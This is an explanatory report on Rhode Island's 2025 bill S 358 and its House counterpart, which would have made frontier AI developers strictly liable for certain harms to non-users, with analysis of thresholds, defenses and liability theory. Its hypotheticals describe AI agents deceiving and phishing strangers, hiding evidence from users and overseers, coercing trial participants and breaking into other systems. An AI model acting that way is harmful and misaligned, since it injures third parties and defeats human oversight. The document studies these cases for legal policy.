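# Rhode Island's 2025 bill on strict liability for harm caused by frontier AI models (S 358)

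## The gap in liability law and Gabriel Weil's proposal to fill it

S 358 (also written S0358 or SB 358) was a Rhode Island Senate bill that would have made the developers of the largest AI models pay for certain injuries their models cause to people who were not using them, however careful the developer had been. Senator Victoria Gu introduced it in February 2025, and LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* (2025) lists nine sponsors, all Democrats. Representative Lauren Carson sponsored a House counterpart, H 5224. According to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025), a Senate committee recommended in March 2025 that the bill be held for further study, and it died in committee without a vote on its merits.

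The sponsors gave their reasons in a March 4 press release, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025). Gu, who chaired the Senate's new committee on AI and emerging technologies, said the bill dealt only with accidents, where a system "does something harmful that the user never intended." She wanted developers to have a reason to take precautions, and called clear liability standards an important first step. Carson wanted a minimum standard in place before Rhode Islanders needed it, and pointed to the fully self-driving cars due on Texas roads that year and to the spread of AI in finance and health care.

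Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, helped design S 358. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives an example of the kind of accident he had in mind. A user tells an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails and steals strangers' identities because that is the easiest way to do it, and it hides this so well that a reasonably careful user would not notice. The user neither intended the harm nor could have foreseen it, so the strangers have no good claim against the user, and the developer is the only party left to sue.

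### What the victim has to prove

People injured by someone else's carelessness normally sue for negligence, the most general part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs for which a victim can claim compensation). Weil (2025) told the House Judiciary Committee in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* that negligence is the only liability rule that clearly applies to AI in all cases. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant failed to take a precaution that a reasonable person would have taken and that would have prevented the injury.

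Courts apply the negligence standard narrowly. Weil points out that when an SUV driver accidentally runs over a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to ask similarly narrow questions about AI, such as whether the developer skipped a well-established safety practice or alignment technique (a method for getting a model to behave as people intend). He thinks they are unlikely to ask whether releasing the model was reasonable at all, given how little anyone knows about controlling such systems. A developer that followed standard industry practice would then owe nothing, even if that practice was known to be inadequate.

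Other scholars think victims stand a better chance, including Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit, and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) consider a model that hacks into bank accounts because its user told it to make money. They find it plausible that the developer is already liable for failing to guard against a dangerous malfunction. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adds that when a model behaves egregiously, the victim will probably be able to find evidence of carelessness. But he worries about the cost of finding it, which lowers the settlements victims can get and may keep some from suing.

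Ramakrishnan and Weil disagree most about cases where no known technique would have stopped the model, so a plaintiff cannot point to an omitted safeguard. Ramakrishnan would still see strong evidence of negligence if the developer released the model knowing of a serious risk, while Weil doubts that courts will examine the decision to release it. Ramakrishnan also describes a gap that Weil's testimony does not address. Negligence law protects people against financial loss or emotional distress only in narrow circumstances, so if a carelessly built sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against anyone. The phishing victims' claims could fail for the same reason, even if they proved carelessness.

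Products liability, which lawyers often describe as strict, holds commercial sellers liable for injuries from defective products. Weil told the committee that it would not cover the many models offered free of charge or as an online service. Ramakrishnan treats the question as more open, because no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

The victim also has to show one of three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes a single unit differ from its specification, like one cracked bottle in a crate. The seller is liable for the harm however good its quality control was, but software copies almost perfectly, so such defects are rare in software. A design defect is present in every unit. Courts look for it by weighing risk against utility, asking whether the maker could have made the product safer without giving up too much in price, performance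 or durability. A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a danger. For both design and warning defects, courts come close to asking what a sensible company would have done, which is why Weil thinks products liability offers victims only marginally more than negligence. He doesn't mention that some courts judge a design by what consumers expect of it, a test that Ramakrishnan calls arguably the only genuinely strict form of design-defect liability. Victims might do better in those courts than Weil suggests.

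Under strict liability, the owner of a pet tiger is liable when it bites someone, and a blasting company is liable when rubble hits a passer-by, however careful they were. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It* (2024), proposes the same rule for people who create powerful AI systems that they do not understand. The relevant legal category is the "abnormally dangerous activity," which is not in common usage and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful. Judges could put frontier AI development in that category without legislation, but they are slow to add to it. As van der Merwe and colleagues note, they also typically refuse to apply it to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their hands. S 358 avoided this difficulty by imposing strict liability through a statute, provided the model had done something that would be wrongful if a human did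 it.

### Would strict liability make developers more careful?

Weil cares at least as much about what developers do before anyone gets hurt. Users harmed by a bad model can switch to another developer, but people who don't use the model can't, so a developer that doesn't pay for their injuries has too little reason to prevent them. Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality.

Some invented figures show how the rules differ. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a stranger a $10 million injury, and a safety measure costing $50,000 would cut the chance to 0.2%. Expected harm falls from $100,000 to $20,000, so the measure saves $80,000 and is worth buying. Whether the developer buys it depends on what the developer expects to pay:

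| Developer's expected cost | Strict liability | Negligence, if courts treat the measure as standard practice | Negligence, if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the measure | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Buys the measure | $70,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

A strictly liable developer buys the measure, because spending $50,000 and carrying the remaining $20,000 of risk is cheaper than carrying the full $100,000. Under negligence, it buys the measure only if it expects a court to find it negligent otherwise. A court that compared these costs would do so, and negligence would then work about as well as strict liability. Weil's argument depends on his prediction that courts will look to established practice instead. Even under strict liability, the developer would rightly decline a further $50,000 measure that halved the remaining risk, because it would save only $10,000.

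TechNet, a national network of technology companies, makes the opposite claim in *HB 8052* (2026), its letter against H 8052, the rewritten House bill of 2026. It writes that liability without regard to care "removes the incentive for investment in safety measures." On the figures above that is wrong, since the strictly liable developer saves $30,000 by investing. But the developer saves more under negligence, $50,000, because adopting a recognized measure also frees it from liability for whatever risk is left. Where good practices exist and courts know them, negligence pushes developers toward them at least as hard as strict liability does. It gives them little reason to go further, and going further matters most if Weil is right that existing practices are not good enough. Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn that under negligence, companies may avoid investigating their models' risks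 for fear of creating evidence for plaintiffs, and they list strict liability among the possible remedies.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, agrees with Weil. In the summary of its own model bill, it calls strict liability a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. But the arithmetic holds only if victims collect damages. If half of them never traced their injury to the model, or never sued, the measure would save the developer $40,000 instead of $80,000, and the developer would not spend the $50,000. TechNet's other complaint, that it is exceptionally hard to trace an injury to a particular development decision, is therefore stronger than its claim about incentives. S 358 would have required a plaintiff to trace the injury to the model's conduct, which is easier than tracing it to a decision inside the company,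 but not easy when the model hides what it did.

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability may lead developers to hold back useful abilities, because they would pay for all the harm their models do but capture only part of the benefit. He imagines a company deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the company has to pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse more often than is good for the public. Weil answers arguments of this kind by saying that governments should subsidize the benefits directly rather than excuse developers from paying for the harms. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the company's reasons for withholding that particular answer, and that nobody is likely to enact a subsidy specific enough to do so.

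His objection is stronger against a general rule of strict liability than against S 358. The bill protected only non-users, so it would not have protected a user who misused the dosage information. It also did not cover harm that the user intended.

### The larger scheme behind the bill

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) had proposed strict liability as one part of a scheme designed around a different problem, which is that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to be compensated. Extinction would leave no one to sue, and a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the company and exhaust any insurance policy. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview with Daniel Filan, Weil said current policies cover at most about $10 billion. A company that can lose no more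 than $10 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $1 trillion.

He proposed two additions to strict liability. The first was compulsory insurance, with coverage that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that this would bring in a more cautious decision-maker. A developer that could neither buy an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself would have to keep its model off the market. The second was a new use of punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Since no court can collect damages after an uninsurable catastrophe, Weil wants juries to make developers pay for the risk of one earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

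Weil's example is an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury finds that deploying this system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, which he would divide among the hundred plaintiffs, giving each $20 million in punitive damages.

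The figure agrees with the general formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is one plaintiff's punitive award, and N is the expected harm too large to compensate, here $2 billion. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, $100,000, and CT is the total expected compensable harm, $10 million, so the plaintiff's share is 1/100. EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable harms. In the example, every participant suffered from the same deception, so EP / EA is 1 and the award is $2 billion × 1/100 = $20 million.

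The example assumes that the trial was certain to go wrong. If it had only a 10% chance of doing so at the time of deployment, expected compensable harm would be $1 million, and the formula would give each plaintiff $200 million, or $20 billion in total. Awards must be that large for a 10% chance of paying them to have an expected cost of $2 billion. But $20 billion is about twice the maximum that, according to Weil, current insurance policies cover. He concedes more generally that punitive damages will not work if these smaller harms, which he calls warning shots, are rare compared with real catastrophes.

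The proposal also faces legal obstacles. Courts currently require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are reluctant to let those damages reach a high multiple of compensation, such as the 200 times in Weil's example.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, took a different approach, setting rules for developers to follow before any harm occurred. Weil (2024) reviewed the May version of the bill in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*. Under that version, developers of the largest models had either to certify that they could reasonably rule out certain hazardous capabilities or to adopt safeguards such as a kill switch and a written safety plan, and they were liable only for breaking these rules. Weil thought the rules reasonable but insufficient, because a developer could follow them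 all and still release a dangerous model, and the state would struggle to prove a safety plan inadequate if nobody had yet thought of a better one. He wanted the bill to include strict liability and compulsory insurance. The bill allowed punitive damages but gave no guidance on their size, and Weil wanted the amount to depend on the uninsurable risk.

S 358 included the strict liability that SB 1047 lacked and prescribed no safety measures. Its House counterpart, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), makes developers strictly liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised." It contains no clause on punitive damages or insurance. Weil still supported both, since the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes a talk in which he presented them alongside strict liability.

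The omissions matter a great deal for catastrophic risk. If the participants in Weil's clinical trial had sued under a law like S 358 and won, the developer would have paid $10 million. Under his full scheme it would have paid $2.01 billion. The bill could still have lowered catastrophic risk indirectly, to the extent that precautions against small accidents also prevent large ones, but it would have given developers no financial reason to pay for precautions that prevent only large ones.

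### Centerpiece or gap-filler

Van der Merwe and colleagues would give tort law a smaller role. If forced to choose, they would govern frontier AI through administrative regulation, with tort law filling the gap until regulation arrives and supporting it afterwards. Lawsuits are slow to arrive, and most settle before a judge can clarify the law. Some harms, such as election interference, give no individual a claim. The threat of liability also deters only companies that judge their own risks soundly, so the most reckless developer may worry least. Nor can damages deter harm beyond what a company can pay.

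Weil replies that regulators would have to estimate the same risks as a jury, but earlier and with less information, because no system has failed yet. He adds that regulators can order companies to adopt known safety practices but have no good way of making them look for new ones. He agrees that courts would develop the rules too slowly, so he wants legislatures to announce strict liability before the first big case. S 358 would have done that for Rhode Island. Weil also proposes compulsory insurance to deal with overconfident developers and punitive damages to deal with harms beyond a company's means. S 358 contained neither, so the objections of van der Merwe and colleagues on those two points hold against the bill even if Weil's full scheme can answer them.

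## Which models, developers and victims the bill covers

S 358 would have applied only to very large AI models and made only their developers liable. The statutory wording quoted below comes from H 5224, its House counterpart. The sponsors presented the two bills as one measure, and *RI S0358* (2025), a record from the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, summarizes S 358 as having the same kinds of thresholds, the same defenses and the same limit to non-users.

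### How large a model has to be

The Rhode Island General Assembly's text of H 5224 defines a "covered model" in two ways. A model qualifies if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and the computing cost more than $100 million. A model also qualifies if someone made it by fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on additional data, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

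The bill covers a model only if it passes both the computing test and the cost test. The cost is the developer's reasonable assessment of the market price of renting the same computing in the cloud when training began, so salaries and data don't count. The two tests coincide when 10^18 operations rent for $1, because 10^26 operations then cost $100 million. If the price falls to 50 cents, a developer can use up to 2 × 10^26 operations without exceeding $100 million, so the bill would not cover some models that pass the computing test.

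TechNet (2025) wrote to the House Judiciary Committee to oppose H 5224, calling the $100 million figure arbitrary and predicting that it would quickly become outdated. H 5224 has no procedure for updating that figure or the computing threshold. The threshold has also become dated, because developers have learned to get more out of each operation. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published data on how the company trains its Claude models (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The bill would not cover those models, regardless of their cost.

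The bill may still have covered the very largest models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, points out that a statement about "most" models allows for the company's biggest to exceed 10^26. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If these accounts are right, the bill would have covered some leading models and missed others that are nearly as capable.

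TechNet was therefore right that the thresholds would become outdated, but so far this has freed developers from liability rather than burdening them. Anthropic now thinks 10^26 is too high for regulation. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said such a threshold alone could miss capable models and that the company has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. Making that change in S 358 would have had no effect on its own, because a 10^25 training run costs $5 million at 50 cents per 10^18 operations and would still fail the $100 million test.

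The victim would also have to prove that the model meets the thresholds. IT之家 notes that the large laboratories usually keep secret how much computing power they use for training, for competitive reasons. Someone suing over a break-in by an AI agent would have to get that figure from the developer in court before knowing whether the law applied.

TechNet also objected that the bill treated models above a certain size as inherently dangerous, whatever their use. California's governor had made a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047, and the Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025), a group of chambers of commerce and trade associations that included TechNet, quoted his veto message to the committee. The objection is weaker against S 358, because a developer would have owed nothing under the bill for a large model that never injured anyone.

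### Copies, fine-tunes and a gap between the definitions

A developer could easily escape a law that covered only the original model, since customers mostly use copies and adaptations. H 5224 therefore extends to a "covered model derivative," which can be any of the following:

- an unmodified copy, such as one that a hospital runs on its own computers;
- a copy with changes other than fine-tuning, for instance one that someone has compressed to run on cheaper chips;
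- a copy that someone has fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, costing no more than $1 million;
- a copy combined with other software, such as the browser and email account that turn a model into an agent.

The "developer" is whoever performed the initial training of a covered model, or whoever fine-tuned one extensively enough to create a new covered model. A clinic that spends $20,000 adapting a covered model to its paperwork doesn't become a developer. If the adapted model injures a non-user, the company that trained the original faces strict liability. A business also doesn't become a developer by selling access to somebody else's model, although Weil said in the sponsors' press release that victims would be able to claim from those who create *and* provide AI systems.

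The numbers for fine-tuned models do not meet. A fine-tune stops being a derivative once it costs more than $1 million, but it doesn't become a covered model until it costs more than $10 million and uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations. At an assumed price of 50 cents per 10^18 operations, four fine-tunes of a covered model would fare as follows:

| Operations used | Cost | Status under H 5224 |
|---|---|---|
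| 5 × 10^23 | $250,000 | Derivative; the original developer is liable |
| 10^25 | $5 million | Neither a derivative of this kind nor a covered model |
| 2.5 × 10^25 | $12.5 million | Neither a derivative of this kind nor a covered model |
| 4 × 10^25 | $20 million | New covered model; the company that fine-tuned it is liable |

This looks like a drafting mistake, since there is no obvious reason to cover small and large adaptations but exempt those in between. Raising the $1 million cap to $10 million would have covered the $5 million fine-tune but not the $12.5 million one, which exceeds that cap and uses too few operations to qualify as a covered model. A simpler fix would have been to treat every fine-tuned copy as a derivative unless it qualified as a covered model itself.

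The last item in the list of derivatives may help some victims. Models are almost always deployed with other software, so a plaintiff could argue that the $5 million fine-tune became a derivative as soon as its maker built it into a product. The developer would answer that this reading makes the $1 million cap pointless, because almost every fine-tune over the cap would still count as a derivative under the last item. Courts try not to read statutes in a way that leaves part of them without effect, so I would not expect the plaintiff to win this argument easily.

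Companies can also train a smaller model on a large model's answers. The smaller model may gain much of the larger one's ability, but it is not a copy, so the bill does not cover it unless its own training passes the thresholds.

### Injuries to people who were not using the model

H 5224 makes developers strictly liable only for injuries to "a non-user" of the model. Weil told the House committee that such people "did not opt in to the risks" of frontier AI.

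The limit excludes some sympathetic victims. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he became deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot and, in February 2024, took his own life. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) recounts that his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google for negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices, among other claims, and that a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. S 358 would not have helped her, however large the model, because her son was the user and a parent's claim for wrongful death generally depends on the claim the child would have had. Weil's reason for the limit applies poorly here, since it is hard to argue that a 14-year-old knowingly opted in to such a risk. Still, the ruling let Garcia pursue her claims under existing law, and H 5224 would not have removed them.

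A pedestrian hit by a driverless car is much closer to the victim the sponsors had in mind, and Carson cited such cars as a reason for the bill. The pedestrian is plainly a non-user with a physical injury, but the driving software would also have to be a covered model or a derivative of one. If the manufacturer had trained a specialized driving model with only 10^25 operations, the pedestrian would have no claim under the bill. A passenger hurt in the same crash might have no claim even if the model were large enough to be covered, because the passenger may count as a user.

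H 5224 doesn't define "user," and TechNet asked whether the word meant consumers, deployers (businesses that put a model into use) or both. Suppose a bank runs a covered model as a customer-service agent, and the agent sends a customer's savings to a stranger. The customer can sue the developer under the bill if the bank is the only user, but not if the customer counts as a user too. A developer also escapes strict liability when the user could reasonably have anticipated the model's conduct. A broad definition would therefore disqualify some victims and add people whose foresight could spare the developer from strict liability.

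If an agent steals the identity of a woman who uses the same model to plan her meals, she is not a "non-user of the covered model" under a literal reading. A court would probably ask whether she was using the model when the injury happened, which fits the sponsors' stated purpose, but a one-line definition would have settled the question.

Non-users must also show an injury that meets the "actual harm element of an ordinary negligence claim." A negligence plaintiff must have suffered a real loss, whereas a landowner can sue a trespasser who damaged nothing. If an AI agent broke into a stranger's computer and left without taking or damaging anything, the stranger would probably have no claim under the bill, even though the break-in was a crime.

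It is less clear whether "actual harm" covers people who lose only money. Ramakrishnan points out that negligence law often denies them compensation. If courts treat that rule as a limit on whom a defendant must protect, lost money still counts as "actual harm", and the victims of Weil's phishing agent can recover. If courts treat it as part of the harm requirement, those victims cannot, and the bill fails in the example Weil uses to justify it. The first reading seems better because Carson named finance among her concerns, but the bill's text does not settle the question.

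The bill does not cover defamation. If a chatbot falsely tells a user that a neighbor has a fraud conviction and the neighbor loses a job over it, the neighbor would have to rely on ordinary defamation law, despite being a non-user.

### Developers who cannot control later uses

The Rhode Island Business Coalition argued that the original developer can see little or nothing of how a deployer uses a model and has no control over that use. Many products combine several models from different teams. The coalition wrote that deployers are often best placed to understand the risks of a particular use and to monitor the product once it is on the market. It proposed that whoever controls a step in a model's development should be responsible for that step.

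TechNet wrote that developers would be liable for models built on theirs "regardless of the acts of intervening third parties." It said this would "completely foreclose" the open release of large models, in which developers publish the weights for anyone to download and change. It also said developers could not account for every later misuse.

Under H 5224, the developer is strictly liable only if neither the user nor any intermediary intended the model's conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. An intermediary is someone who fine-tuned the model, scaffolded it (surrounded it with software that lets it plan and use tools) or otherwise modified it. Suppose a company downloads an open model, removes its safety training and sells it as a hacking tool. The company can anticipate break-ins, so the original developer is not strictly liable for them. TechNet's claim about misuse was wrong.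 TechNet (2026) was more careful in its letter on the 2026 rewrite, which dropped the thresholds and the non-user limit. It acknowledged that developers would be exposed only where the user or intermediary was neither negligent nor engaged in intentional misconduct.

The remaining cases are accidents that nobody downstream could have foreseen. Suppose a freight company fine-tunes an open model to schedule deliveries, and the model breaks into a competitor's booking system to free up a loading dock. If the tendency to do this came from the original training, the coalition's own principle would put liability on the developer, who controlled that step. If it came from the fine-tuning, the principle would put liability on the freight company, but the bill would still put it on the developer. The objection about control is sound in the second case, though a victim could rarely tell which case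 applied.

The clause also has a gap concerning deployers who use a model without modifying it. The coalition's letter mentions these deployers but not the gap itself. They are not intermediaries under H 5224, so their foresight protects the developer only if they count as "users." If they don't, the developer could still be strictly liable when a deployer puts an unmodified model into a job where harm was predictable.

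Open release would certainly have become more expensive for models above the thresholds. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for problems, correct or withdraw the model, and raise prices to cover the risk. A company that publishes the weights can do none of this for copies already in circulation, and it would have remained liable for unforeseeable accidents involving any copy that still counted as a derivative. Some developers would probably have stopped publishing their largest models. Ramakrishnan's objection about withheld benefits is strong here, because a developer earns little from a model it gives away. But "completely foreclose" is too strong, because the bill would have left developers free to publish any model below the thresholds, and Anthropic's figures suggest such models can now be very capable.

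## When the developer would have to pay

Under the Rhode Island General Assembly's text of H 5224, the developer of a covered model would have had to pay an injured non-user only if the model factually and proximately caused the injury by doing something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime "if undertaken by an adult human of sound mind." The victim would also have had to show that neither the user nor any intermediary intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. BillTrack50 describes the same human-conduct test in S 358, along with the same presumption about a model's mental state.

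The rule is strict only in that a court would ignore how carefully the developer had trained and tested the model. The court would still have to decide whether the model's own conduct was wrongful. Employers are in a similar position under what lawyers call vicarious liability. If a delivery driver runs a red light at work and hits a cyclist, the employer has to pay even if it hired and trained the driver well. But the employer owes nothing if the driver was careful and the cyclist swerved into the van.

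An employer pays only for wrongs connected to the job. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that defrauds somebody in an unrelated exchange while shopping for party supplies, and he thinks a court would have to stretch the usual rule to make anyone pay. An organization that trains a young worker also doesn't pay for what the worker later does for somebody else. For the same reason, Ramakrishnan argues, vicarious liability would not reach the developer of an open model once other people had downloaded it. H 5224 has neither limit, so victims could recover in some cases where an employer would owe nothing.

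### An agent that turns to phishing

Take the strangers whose identities the phishing agent stole in Weil's example. Weil writes that current Rhode Island law would require them to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken, which may be impossible. S 358 would have changed what they had to prove:

| | Negligence claim against the developer | Claim under S 358 |
|---|---|---|
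| Developer's conduct | It omitted a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken | Nothing to prove |
| Agent's conduct | No separate requirement | It would be a tort or crime if a human did it |
| Causation | The precaution would have prevented the theft | The agent's conduct caused the theft |
| User and intermediaries | No separate requirement | They neither intended the conduct nor could reasonably have anticipated it |

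Causation has two parts. The agent's emails are a factual cause of the theft if the theft would not have happened without them. They are also a proximate cause if the injury is closely enough connected to the wrong. If a victim broke her arm when a tree fell on her car as she drove to the bank to freeze her account, the emails would be a factual cause of the broken arm but not a proximate one. The identity theft itself is closely enough connected to the emails. Tracing it to this particular agent is harder because the agent has hidden evidence of its involvement.

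The victims have probably lost only money, and it is uncertain whether that satisfies the bill's "actual harm" requirement. *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a case Ramakrishnan discusses, suggests it does. Accountants carelessly prepared an audit report for a client, and a lender who relied on it lost money. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because the accountants had no duty to protect the lender from that kind of loss, but it didn't deny that the loss was real. On that reasoning, the phishing victims have suffered actual harm, and they don't need to show a duty under negligence law because the agent's conduct would be fraud if a human did it.

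A lender misled by a careless AI accountant would probably still lose a suit against the developer. A human accountant in the same position would not have been liable to the lender for negligence, so the claim would not meet the human-conduct test. For purely financial losses, S 358 would therefore have helped plaintiffs mainly when the model did something like fraud or theft.

The last condition is awkward for victims because they must prove what other people could not have foreseen. Weil's example avoids this difficulty by assuming that a careful user would neither prevent nor detect the phishing. But if newspapers had already reported several cases of business agents turning to fraud, the developer could argue that any user should have anticipated another. Developers would therefore find it easier to avoid strict liability for a model's harmful behavior as that behavior became better known.

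Weil testified to the House committee that users who could have anticipated the wrongful conduct are likely to be liable under current law. That is often true, but a user can foresee a risk without being careless about it. A user might know that one business agent in 100,000 commits fraud, supervise an agent sensibly, and still have it commit fraud. The user would not be negligent, and the developer would not be strictly liable, because the user could have anticipated the fraud. That defeats Weil's stated aim of making the developer pay when everyone who used or modified the model is innocent. H 8052, the 2026 rewrite, replaced the condition about what the user could have anticipated with one about whether the user or intermediary had been negligent.

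### How a jury would decide what a model intended

Fraud requires that the wrongdoer know a statement is false, or not care whether it is true, and intend the victim to rely on it. H 5224 allows the victims to establish this mental state by comparing the agent with a human. If the jury finds that a person who took similar actions in similar circumstances would more likely than not have had that mental state, it must presume that the agent had it too. Someone who posed as a bank to collect passwords and then deleted the evidence plainly would have had it.

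The developer can try to rebut the presumption, for example with logs suggesting that the agent mistook a forged email for the bank's real newsletter and was only forwarding it. Many presumptions in American civil cases disappear once the other side offers evidence against them, but under this one the jury must still find that the agent had the mental state unless the developer persuades them otherwise. This advantage for victims is reasonable because the developer usually knows far more than they do about how the model works.

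H 5224 also bars developers from defending themselves by arguing that AI systems can't have mental states. Without that clause, the presumption would be nearly useless, because any developer could call an expert to testify that software has no intentions. A jury that agreed would have to reject a fraud claim, however deceptive the emails were.

TechNet (2026) made essentially that argument in its letter opposing H 8052, which kept the presumption. It wrote that AI systems have no intent, knowledge or purpose and merely "generate outputs based on statistical patterns in training data," and it called the presumption an unworkable legal fiction that improperly anthropomorphizes software.

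Weil had already answered this objection in 2025. He acknowledged that many people doubt AI systems have mental states, but said the presumption simply extends to AI the inference a judge or jury would draw from similar human conduct. Ramakrishnan thinks the presumption is less of a fiction than critics suppose. He argues that an agent that can pursue ends in service of its goals can have an intention in the sense the law requires, whether or not it is conscious. TechNet's account of how models work does not really answer either point, since a jury can recognize a deceptive scheme without knowing what, if anything, the model experiences.

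Other states have also started comparing models with humans. Ramakrishnan notes that California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to plan for certain dangers, including conduct by a model that would be a serious crime if a human committed it. S 358 would have used the comparison to determine who pays for harm, rather than what a safety plan must address.

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, objected in AI Frontiers that the presumption would make it much easier for plaintiffs to win, because models are opaque and intent is hard to prove even in humans. He is right about the effect, but he describes the presumption as applying automatically to any tort that depends on a mental state, and leaves out the comparison with a human that the jury has to make first.

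In its 2025 letter, TechNet complained that the bill conflated negligence with intentional torts and crimes, which require different mental states. H 5224 lists them as alternatives, and each keeps its own requirements. If a driving model misses a stop sign, the victim can claim negligence without proving intent, but the phishing victims must prove fraud. A smaller problem is that the presumption applies only to "torts," so a victim who could show that the model had committed a crime, but no tort, would have to prove its mental state without the presumption.

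### What the two defenses add

H 5224 gives the developer two affirmative defenses, which the developer has to prove. The first is that the model met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. The second is that the injury resulted from a capabilities failure, in which the model performed worse than its user expected but did nothing that would be wrongful if a human did it.

A driverless car whose software is a covered model might hit a child who runs out from behind a parked van, even if it brakes as quickly as an attentive driver would. A human who drove the same way would not have been negligent, so the claim would fail before the developer needed either defense. It would fail even if the developer could have installed a cheap sensor that detects children behind vans. Weil supports strict liability partly because it rewards developers for going beyond established practice,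 but S 358 would have stopped rewarding them once their models performed as safely as a careful person.

If the car instead runs a red light and hits the child, the victim can satisfy the human-conduct test, and the developer's extensive testing is no excuse. The developer might answer that its cars crash much less often than human drivers do. If a good overall record satisfied the human standard of care, the first defense would excuse individual mistakes. A court would probably reject that reading, since a person who runs a red light is negligent even after thirty years of safe driving.

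Average performance would also be hard to apply as a standard. Ramakrishnan points out that if nearly all doctors relied on the same diagnostic model, its error rate would become the profession's error rate, so the model could never fall below the standard. He also imagines a general-purpose assistant that runs a house and burns it down, a case with no obvious group of humans to compare it with. TechNet similarly calls the first defense vague and unworkable for models that perform many functions. But the victim would face this problem before the developer, because proving the assistant negligent also requires a human standard.

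If courts judge each incident separately, the first defense adds little, because a model that met the relevant standard of care was not negligent and the victim should already have lost. The defense could matter for crimes that require no fault. In some states, a clerk commits a crime by selling alcohol to a minor, even if the minor has a convincing fake ID. Suppose a store's sales model makes such a sale and the buyer drives drunk into a pedestrian. The model's conduct might satisfy the human-conduct test, but the developer could prove that a careful clerk would have made the same sale. The defense may also clarify the standard for specialized work. A model that reads medical scans should be compared with radiologists, not with ordinary adults, who would be careless to read scans at all.

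The capabilities-failure defense adds even less, because the developer must show that the model's conduct does not satisfy the human-conduct test. Suppose a pharmacy uses a covered model to translate labels into Spanish. The model translates "evening" as "tarde," which can also mean afternoon, and a patient falls ill after taking the medicine too early. A careful translator might have chosen the same word, so this is a capabilities failure and the developer owes nothing. If the model had instead left the English word "once" untranslated, the patient might have read it as the Spanish word for eleven and taken eleven pills. A careful translator of medicine labels would have caught that error, so the developer would probably fail to prove the defense.

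TechNet says this line would be hard to draw and would make the outcome of lawsuits uncertain. The translation example suggests that some cases would be close, though juries draw the same line whenever someone sues a human professional. The condition about what users could anticipate may be a more serious obstacle for victims of ordinary errors. Everyone knows that models make mistakes, and H 5224 does not specify whether a user must have been able to anticipate the particular mistake or only mistakes in general. If general awareness were enough to bar a claim, S 358 would have covered few negligent errors.

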